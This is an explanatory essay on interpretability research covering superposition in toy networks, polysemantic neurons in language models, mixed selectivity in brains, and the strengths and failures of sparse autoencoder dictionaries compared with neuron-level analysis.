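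Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network represented only the most important features, each in its own dimension. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them by sharing dimensions between them. Sharing began with the less important features, often in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and gradually spread to the most important ones. Without the ReLU, the network never shared dimensions, however rare the features were.

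*Toy Models of Superposition* also examines an even smaller network, with two features and one dimension, and varies how rare the features are and how important the second one is. Depending on these two settings, the network ignores the second feature, shares the dimension between both features, or gives it entirely to the second, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

### When a dedicated dimension pays

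A short calculation, which uses the paper's assumptions but does not come from the paper, shows why rarity matters so much. In this example, two equally important features share one dimension. Each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, and has a random value between 0 and 1 when present.

If the network stores only one feature, it rebuilds that feature perfectly. Its best constant output for the other is the average, *p*/2, which gives an expected squared error of *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

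The network could instead store both features in opposite directions, with no bias, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. It then makes an error only when both are present, which happens with probability *p*². The larger value then comes out too low by the smaller one, and the smaller one comes out as zero. Both errors equal the smaller value, whose square averages 1/6, so the expected cost is *p*² × 2 × 1/6 = *p*²/3.

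If each feature is present 1% of the time, the loss is about 0.0033 when only one is stored and about 0.000033 when both are, a hundred times less. The two losses are equal at *p* = 4/7, so a dedicated dimension is better only if each feature is present more than 57% of the time.

The loss from sharing also depends on how often the features occur together. If both are present with probability *q*, the loss is *q*/3. It is zero for features that never occur together, which fits the way InceptionV1 spread its car feature over dog neurons. For features that always occur together, it is *p*/3, slightly more than the loss from storing only one.

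Differences in importance matter less when features are rare. If *p* = 0.01 and the features are independent, leaving out the second feature is better only when it is at least about 200 times less important than the first. Giving a feature its own dimension is therefore worthwhile when the feature is common, often occurs alongside the features it would otherwise share a dimension with, or is far more important than they are.

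The ReLU is essential to this result. In a similar calculation, Shi and colleagues use features that are either present or absent. The best linear readout leaves half the variation in each feature unexplained, however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout becomes almost perfect as they get rarer.

### Computing with shared neurons

Features share dimensions in these toy networks, but the hidden layer has no activation function. Rotating its axes would change nothing, so it makes little sense to ask whether one of its units has a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network, with a ReLU in the hidden layer, to output the absolute value of each feature, which now ranged from −1 to 1.

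Two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this solution. The team then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each.

Each neuron represented a single feature when the features were common, and several when they were rare enough. Even with shared neurons, the network could still compute absolute values accurately enough to be useful. At intermediate frequencies, some neurons were monosemantic and others polysemantic, and the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic.

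The researchers also traced how some neurons handle more than one feature. In one arrangement, a neuron receives one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −½, and passes its activation to their outputs with weights ½ and 2 respectively. The first feature interferes strongly with the second, but the second barely affects the first. Another neuron suppresses the second output when the first feature would wrongly raise it. This can push the output below zero, but the final ReLU sets it back to zero.

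Many of the shared neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with smaller weights. Their strongest activations would therefore appear to represent a single feature, while their weaker ones would come from a mix of features. The Trump neuron in CLIP showed a similar pattern, but its weaker responses were to people associated with Trump, whereas the toy network's features were unrelated to each other. The toy network shows that superposition can produce this pattern, but not that it did so in CLIP.

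### Evidence from language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for both kinds of neuron in seven language models that are small by current standards, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, or learned weights. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect more than 100 features from the activations of a limited number of neurons. A feature that a probe can detect from a single neuron might have its own neuron, while one that requires several might be in superposition.

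In the early layers, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to compound phrases such as "social security" but not to phrases containing just one of the two words. They found many that seemed to do this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons also fired for a large number of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed.

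Phrases are well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at any given word. This makes them like the features in the calculation that are never active at the same time.

Needing several neurons does not prove superposition, though, because the model may be composing simpler features. For example, it might recognise a living female footballer by combining separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football". Shi and colleagues point out that the neurons for "social security" might likewise respond to finer features that the phrase combines. They add that Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that a layer has more features than neurons.

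In the middle layers, the team found neurons that seemed dedicated to one context, such as French text. Another neuron fired on the word "return" only in code written in the programming language Go. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's prediction error on French text by 8%, but in the largest model, with about 40 times as many neurons, removing one raised it by only 0.2%. The researchers thought these neurons were monosemantic but said this was extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also fired on French names in text in other languages, and a random sample of text could easily miss a rare second meaning.

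A neuron that responds to both financial banks and river banks looks polysemantic, but it may simply detect the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examined this possibility. In nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, the same word used in two senses activated more similar sets of neurons than two different words with the same meaning did. Correcting for this in GPT-2, an early language model, reclassified only about 10% of the neurons that a standard measure had flagged as polysemantic, which Ait Hou and Hwa call a conservative estimate. Shared words also cannot explain a neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

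*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides less direct evidence for superposition. In its toy model, when all features share dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions halves the loss. Four families of language models roughly followed this pattern. But as Shi and colleagues note, the analysis treats each word or word fragment as a feature and examines only the final stage, which chooses the next one. It therefore provides little evidence about the neurons before that stage.

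Other recent results suggest that small groups of neurons can control some model behaviors on their own. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups without choosing the tasks in advance. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and grouped neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. The team kept these six neurons and four others that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts, and removed the rest of the roughly 86,000 neurons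 in those layers. The model's predictions after "an" mostly stayed the same.

Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference because the others could compensate, much like the mother cells in Lettvin's story. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron disrupted the prediction.

Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Shilov and colleagues suggest that dedicating neurons to a task may be worthwhile when the task is frequent and needs a precise answer, which is close to what the toy calculation implies. They did not test this, and their method also finds frequent tasks more easily. The result also does not show that these neurons serve only one task, since a neuron in a small group for one task can also serve others.

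### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron with several meanings is not enough to establish superposition, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes. Chan describes three alternatives in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*:

- The network has no more features than neurons, but their directions do not line up with the neurons. Training may stop at a good but untidy solution, or one neuron may represent two features that usually occur together. Some calculations also require mixing. A network can multiply two numbers using *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, and its neurons then respond to sums and differences of *x* and *y*.
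- The network represents some features in a way that is not a direction. In InceptionV1, for example, scaling all the activations in one layer up or down can change the label from "cougar" to "fire screen". If features were purely directions, scaling should change only their strength.
- The network memorises its data with something like a lookup table, so that the patterns of activation have no meaningful parts at all.

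Chan considered untidy solutions one of the most likely alternatives to superposition, and thought the known examples of lookup tables were probably too contrived for training to produce. He had no clear example of a real network with polysemantic neurons but no superposition, and he expected superposition to explain a substantial share of cases.

Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and others in which features sometimes shared a neuron even though the small networks had enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and training then kept them together. Nobody has measured how much this effect and a shortage of neurons each contribute to sharing in a large trained network.

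If a layer has no more features than neurons, rotating the axes may be enough to separate the features. If it has more, no rotation can give every feature its own axis, and researchers need a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons.

### Mixed selectivity in brains

In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues described neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, that respond to combinations of the variables in a task, a property they called mixed selectivity. This can look like superposition, but instead of fitting more features into a limited number of dimensions, its proposed benefit is to make the activity of a population vary along more dimensions, so that later neurons can extract more information from it.

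In the coloured shapes example, a later neuron could not select just black circles and white triangles from the outputs of separate shape and colour neurons. Adding one neuron that fires only for black circles solves the problem. The later neuron gives the white and triangle neurons a weight of 1 each and the new neuron a weight of 2, and fires if the total exceeds 1.5.

The mixing has to be nonlinear, because the later neuron could add separate responses to "black" and "circle" itself. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that recordings show only marginal evidence of purely linear mixing.

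*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar arrangement in animals that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to work out which direction led to a reward. Some neurons responded to specific combinations of cues, and a fairly small number of them represented the correct direction accurately. The amount of mixing also varies between brain regions. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, found nonlinear mixed selectivity in more neurons in the prefrontal cortex of macaques than in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain.

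Orhan and Ma showed in 2015 that, in one model, mixing variables reduces how accurately an observer can estimate each stimulus separately. Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis does not cover a readout like the ReLU in the toy models, which can filter out interference between rare features.

Whether biological neurons also use superposition is an open question. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) treats the idea that they do as an assumption that needs testing, and its experiments use only artificial networks. It also mentions some evidence against the idea. Certain visual cells, including some that respond to faces, have strikingly similar preferences across individuals and species, which suggests that some prominent features reliably get dedicated neurons.

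Recordings from human patients do not establish whether the brain uses superposition. If each cell in the medial temporal lobe responds to 50 to 150 things, superposition could be the reason. But superposition works best when the features that share a neuron rarely occur together, and the Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Aniston's co-star Lisa Kudrow. That response seems more likely to reflect an association between the two actresses than a way to represent more features with fewer neurons.

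## Learned features as a replacement for neurons

When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, a list of its neurons cannot have one entry per feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a longer list, called a dictionary, from the layer's activations. Each entry is a latent. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent may not match anything the network represents.

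### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder receives a layer's activations as a list of numbers, *x*, and tries to output the same list:

1. The encoder computes an activation for each latent, *f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ). The weights *w*ᵢ and the bias *b*ᵢ come from training.
2. The decoder rebuilds the original activations as *x*′ = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. Each *d*ᵢ is a direction of length 1 in the layer's activation space, and *c* is a constant.
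3. Training reduces the loss, *L* = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents, and λ sets how much it counts.

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows why the penalty is necessary. The features point 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with a value of 1, the two dimensions hold (1, 0). A dictionary with one latent for each feature can reconstruct this with latent activations of 1, 0 and 0, or with 2, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second. The method therefore relies on the assumption that few features are active at once.

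Training uses no labels and no information about what the rest of the network does with the activations. Researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent means, and they can check their interpretation independently by looking at the latent's effect on the network's output.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million latents

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion sets of activations, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

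One author then scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The examples covered 11 levels of activation, from barely active to the maximum, and he scored 412 of these levels across 162 latents and neurons. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not even guess what the typical neuron represented.

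That is a large difference, although it comes from one scorer who was also an author. The difference was smaller in an automated test, in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron and then used it to pick out the words that the latent or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The team also checked whether the latents only reflected patterns in the text. They shuffled the language model's weights and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the new latents responded to single words, and the team could not make much sense of the others. The richer latents therefore depend on what the model learned.

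In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They used activations from the middle of its residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a time, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or word fragments), leaving around 12 million in use.

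Most of the latents were not copies of individual neurons. The team compared a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

### Is a latent a grandmother cell?

If a latent represents one concept, the network may have a grandmother cell after all, as a direction instead of a neuron. Some of the claims that make up the grandmother-cell idea hold up better than others.

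A latent is highly selective when it is strongly active and less selective when it is weakly active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens that Bricken and colleagues used, but 81% of those that activate one of their latents. The share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. Even 25% is about 190 times the share in the text as a whole. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude whose strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones also occur on references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

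The weak responses could mean that the model is less certain, that the related things share part of the representation, or that the dictionary is slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which. They found that setting weak activations to zero can make latents more specific with little loss in reconstruction. This cutoff resembles the threshold in Bowers's theory. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reported hidden polysemanticity and redundancy among latents.

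Some latents are impressively invariant to the form in which a concept appears. When Claude processed the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, the Golden Gate latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every example. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Another latent responds to many kinds of programming error. It fires on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

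The Arabic latent fails **exclusivity** because it often misses the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a second Arabic latent fires instead. Each latent covers cases that the other misses, so they are not duplicates like the mother cells in Lettvin's story. The representation also involves many neurons. The Arabic latent's direction gives 27 of them a weight of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the neuron that tracks the latent best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

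The evidence for a causal role is much stronger for these latents than for the neurons in the human recordings. Removing the Arabic latent from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. When they set the programming-error latent far below zero, Claude predicted what faulty code would have printed without the error.

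Such extreme settings show that a direction can change the output in a way that fits its label, but not that Claude needs the direction to recognise the bridge. Removing the Arabic latent is better evidence of ordinary use, because that experiment only took away activation that was already there.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides one latent into several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in their dictionary of 512 latents and three in their dictionary of 4,096. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. In Claude, a San Francisco latent split into two in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in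 the largest.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would reveal an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries only summarise. If so, splitting is harmless, and a researcher can choose whichever level of detail is convenient. But whether a concept has a latent at all also depends on the dictionary's size. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary is more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency in the text reaches roughly one divided by the number of latents in use. They estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use.

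Absorption is more troublesome. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked a small Google model for the first letter of various words and looked for latents that encoded the answer. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not fire on the word "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead and supplied the first-letter information. After the team removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, ablating the latent no longer had much effect on the answer.

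The sparsity penalty encourages a general latent to stay off whenever a more specific one is on. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, and that the word "short" activates both with a value of 1. Two separate latents would add 2λ to the loss. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions would reconstruct the activations just as well with an activation of √2, adding only about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent can then stay off for the word "short".

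Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with synthetic data containing four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the autoencoder merged part of the general feature into the specific one. An autoencoder can therefore fail to recover a network's features even if they are sparse and each has its own direction. The team also tested hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models and found absorption in every one.

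If a latent that seems to track deception is used as an alarm, it might miss some kinds of deception because more specific latents activate on them instead. Looking at its strongest activations would not reveal this gap.

### No single dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough dictionary would give the correct list of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

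Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary. These could replace similar latents there, but some resembled several latents at once, as if the larger dictionary had combined them.

The sparsity penalty can also lead a dictionary to combine separate features into one latent. Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, but a blue square then activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each coloured shape, activates only one at a time. It has more entries and a lower penalty, but it doesn't show that colour and shape are separate. In the extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every example in the data, which would explain nothing.

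Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This is good evidence that the dictionary's entries can be divided further, but weaker evidence that the network itself represents Einstein by combining those parts. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that related features point in similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. A network with a dedicated Einstein feature might therefore still give it a direction close to that of "scientist".

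The question of what counts as one unit resembles the problem Plaut and McClelland raised in their toast example. The method does not determine whether a dog, a greyhound or a particular greyhound is the right level of detail. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Circles and tacit knowledge

The search for a complete dictionary also assumes that everything a network represents breaks down into separate directions that people can understand individually. Critics call this the strong feature hypothesis. The Arabic and Golden Gate latents support only the weaker view that many features work this way.

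Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found features that need more than one dimension. They grouped similar latents in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and looked at the activations each group rebuilt. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay in order around a circle.

A circle suits calendar arithmetic because the days repeat each week. If the seven days are evenly spaced around it, moving two days forward is a turn of about 103 degrees. Seven separate latents, one for each day, could identify the days perfectly without showing this order. The team counts a feature as truly multidimensional only if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

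To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 questions about days and 125 of the 144 about months. The researchers also changed the circular representations in Mistral and Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that both models use them for these tasks. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 questions about days correctly, when guessing would give about 7. A model may therefore have a clear structure in its activations that it cannot use for a given task.

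The circles are a problem for the idea that each feature has one direction, but not necessarily for sparse autoencoders, which helped the team find them. A unit could be a small group of latents instead of a single latent.

Tacit knowledge is a deeper problem for learned features. A chess program might always move its knights legally through many small mechanisms working together, without any direction that stands for the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point about minds. Some directions might also have a clear job inside the network but no meaning outside it, like the variable that counts repetitions in a computer program.

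Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found dictionary latents for only about 60% of them. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features to find. They also noted that a model can represent a concept by combining features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. The model may represent some of the missing boroughs this way, without a separate direction for each.

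### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even an imperfect dictionary would be valuable if it helped with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines from a language model's activations. They imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and asked whether adding classifiers built on latents would improve the results.

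With plenty of data, the researcher would have chosen latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Latents also gave no consistent advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test data differed from the training data, latents often did worse than a simple classifier on the original activations.

This result is serious because a dictionary of the network's real concepts should help most when examples are scarce. It does not prove that the latents are meaningless, because a classifier on the original activations can use information the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and absorption would make any single latent a less reliable detector.

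The evidence on steering, which means changing activations to influence a model's output, is more mixed. *AxBench* (2025) tested whether various methods could make a model include a chosen concept in its answers. Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than the other methods.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that poor labels were partly to blame. They matched latents to the topic tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, kept the best matches and chose a steering strength for each one. The latents then did almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still not as well as prompting. They consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison because the model was trained to follow instructions.

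### The return to neurons

If latents divide differently from one dictionary to another, neurons have the clear advantage of being parts of the network itself. Arora and colleagues, who found that about 100 neurons can control verb agreement, also compared neurons with latents on that task by measuring how few of each could reproduce the model's preference for the right verb when everything else was held at its average activation.

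Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are because they used the layer's output, where the next set of weights has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that step, and the number of units needed fell by a factor of about 100. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder latents. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost completely, without the reconstruction error that an autoencoder adds.

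They then asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 influential neurons. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

These neurons have a causal role but are not grandmother cells. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one that helps produce "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". A full circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, according to the researchers.

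Another approach is to train networks whose neurons are easier to understand from the start. Bricken and colleagues tried this by limiting how many neurons could be active at once, even to just one, but the neurons remained polysemantic. They explained why with the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that word perfectly but guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words and the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that fires for two features.

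In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI instead forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They then removed everything a given task did not need. The remaining neurons often matched natural concepts, with a small number of simple connections between them. However, making the weights sparser also made the models less capable.

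The team mainly aims to train a moderate-sized model, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, that people can interpret completely, according to a post also titled *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Neurons that become clear when a model is constrained to have sparse weights provide little evidence about how an ordinary network arranges its concepts. The team has also begun using sparse models to explain an existing dense model, but has only preliminary results so far.
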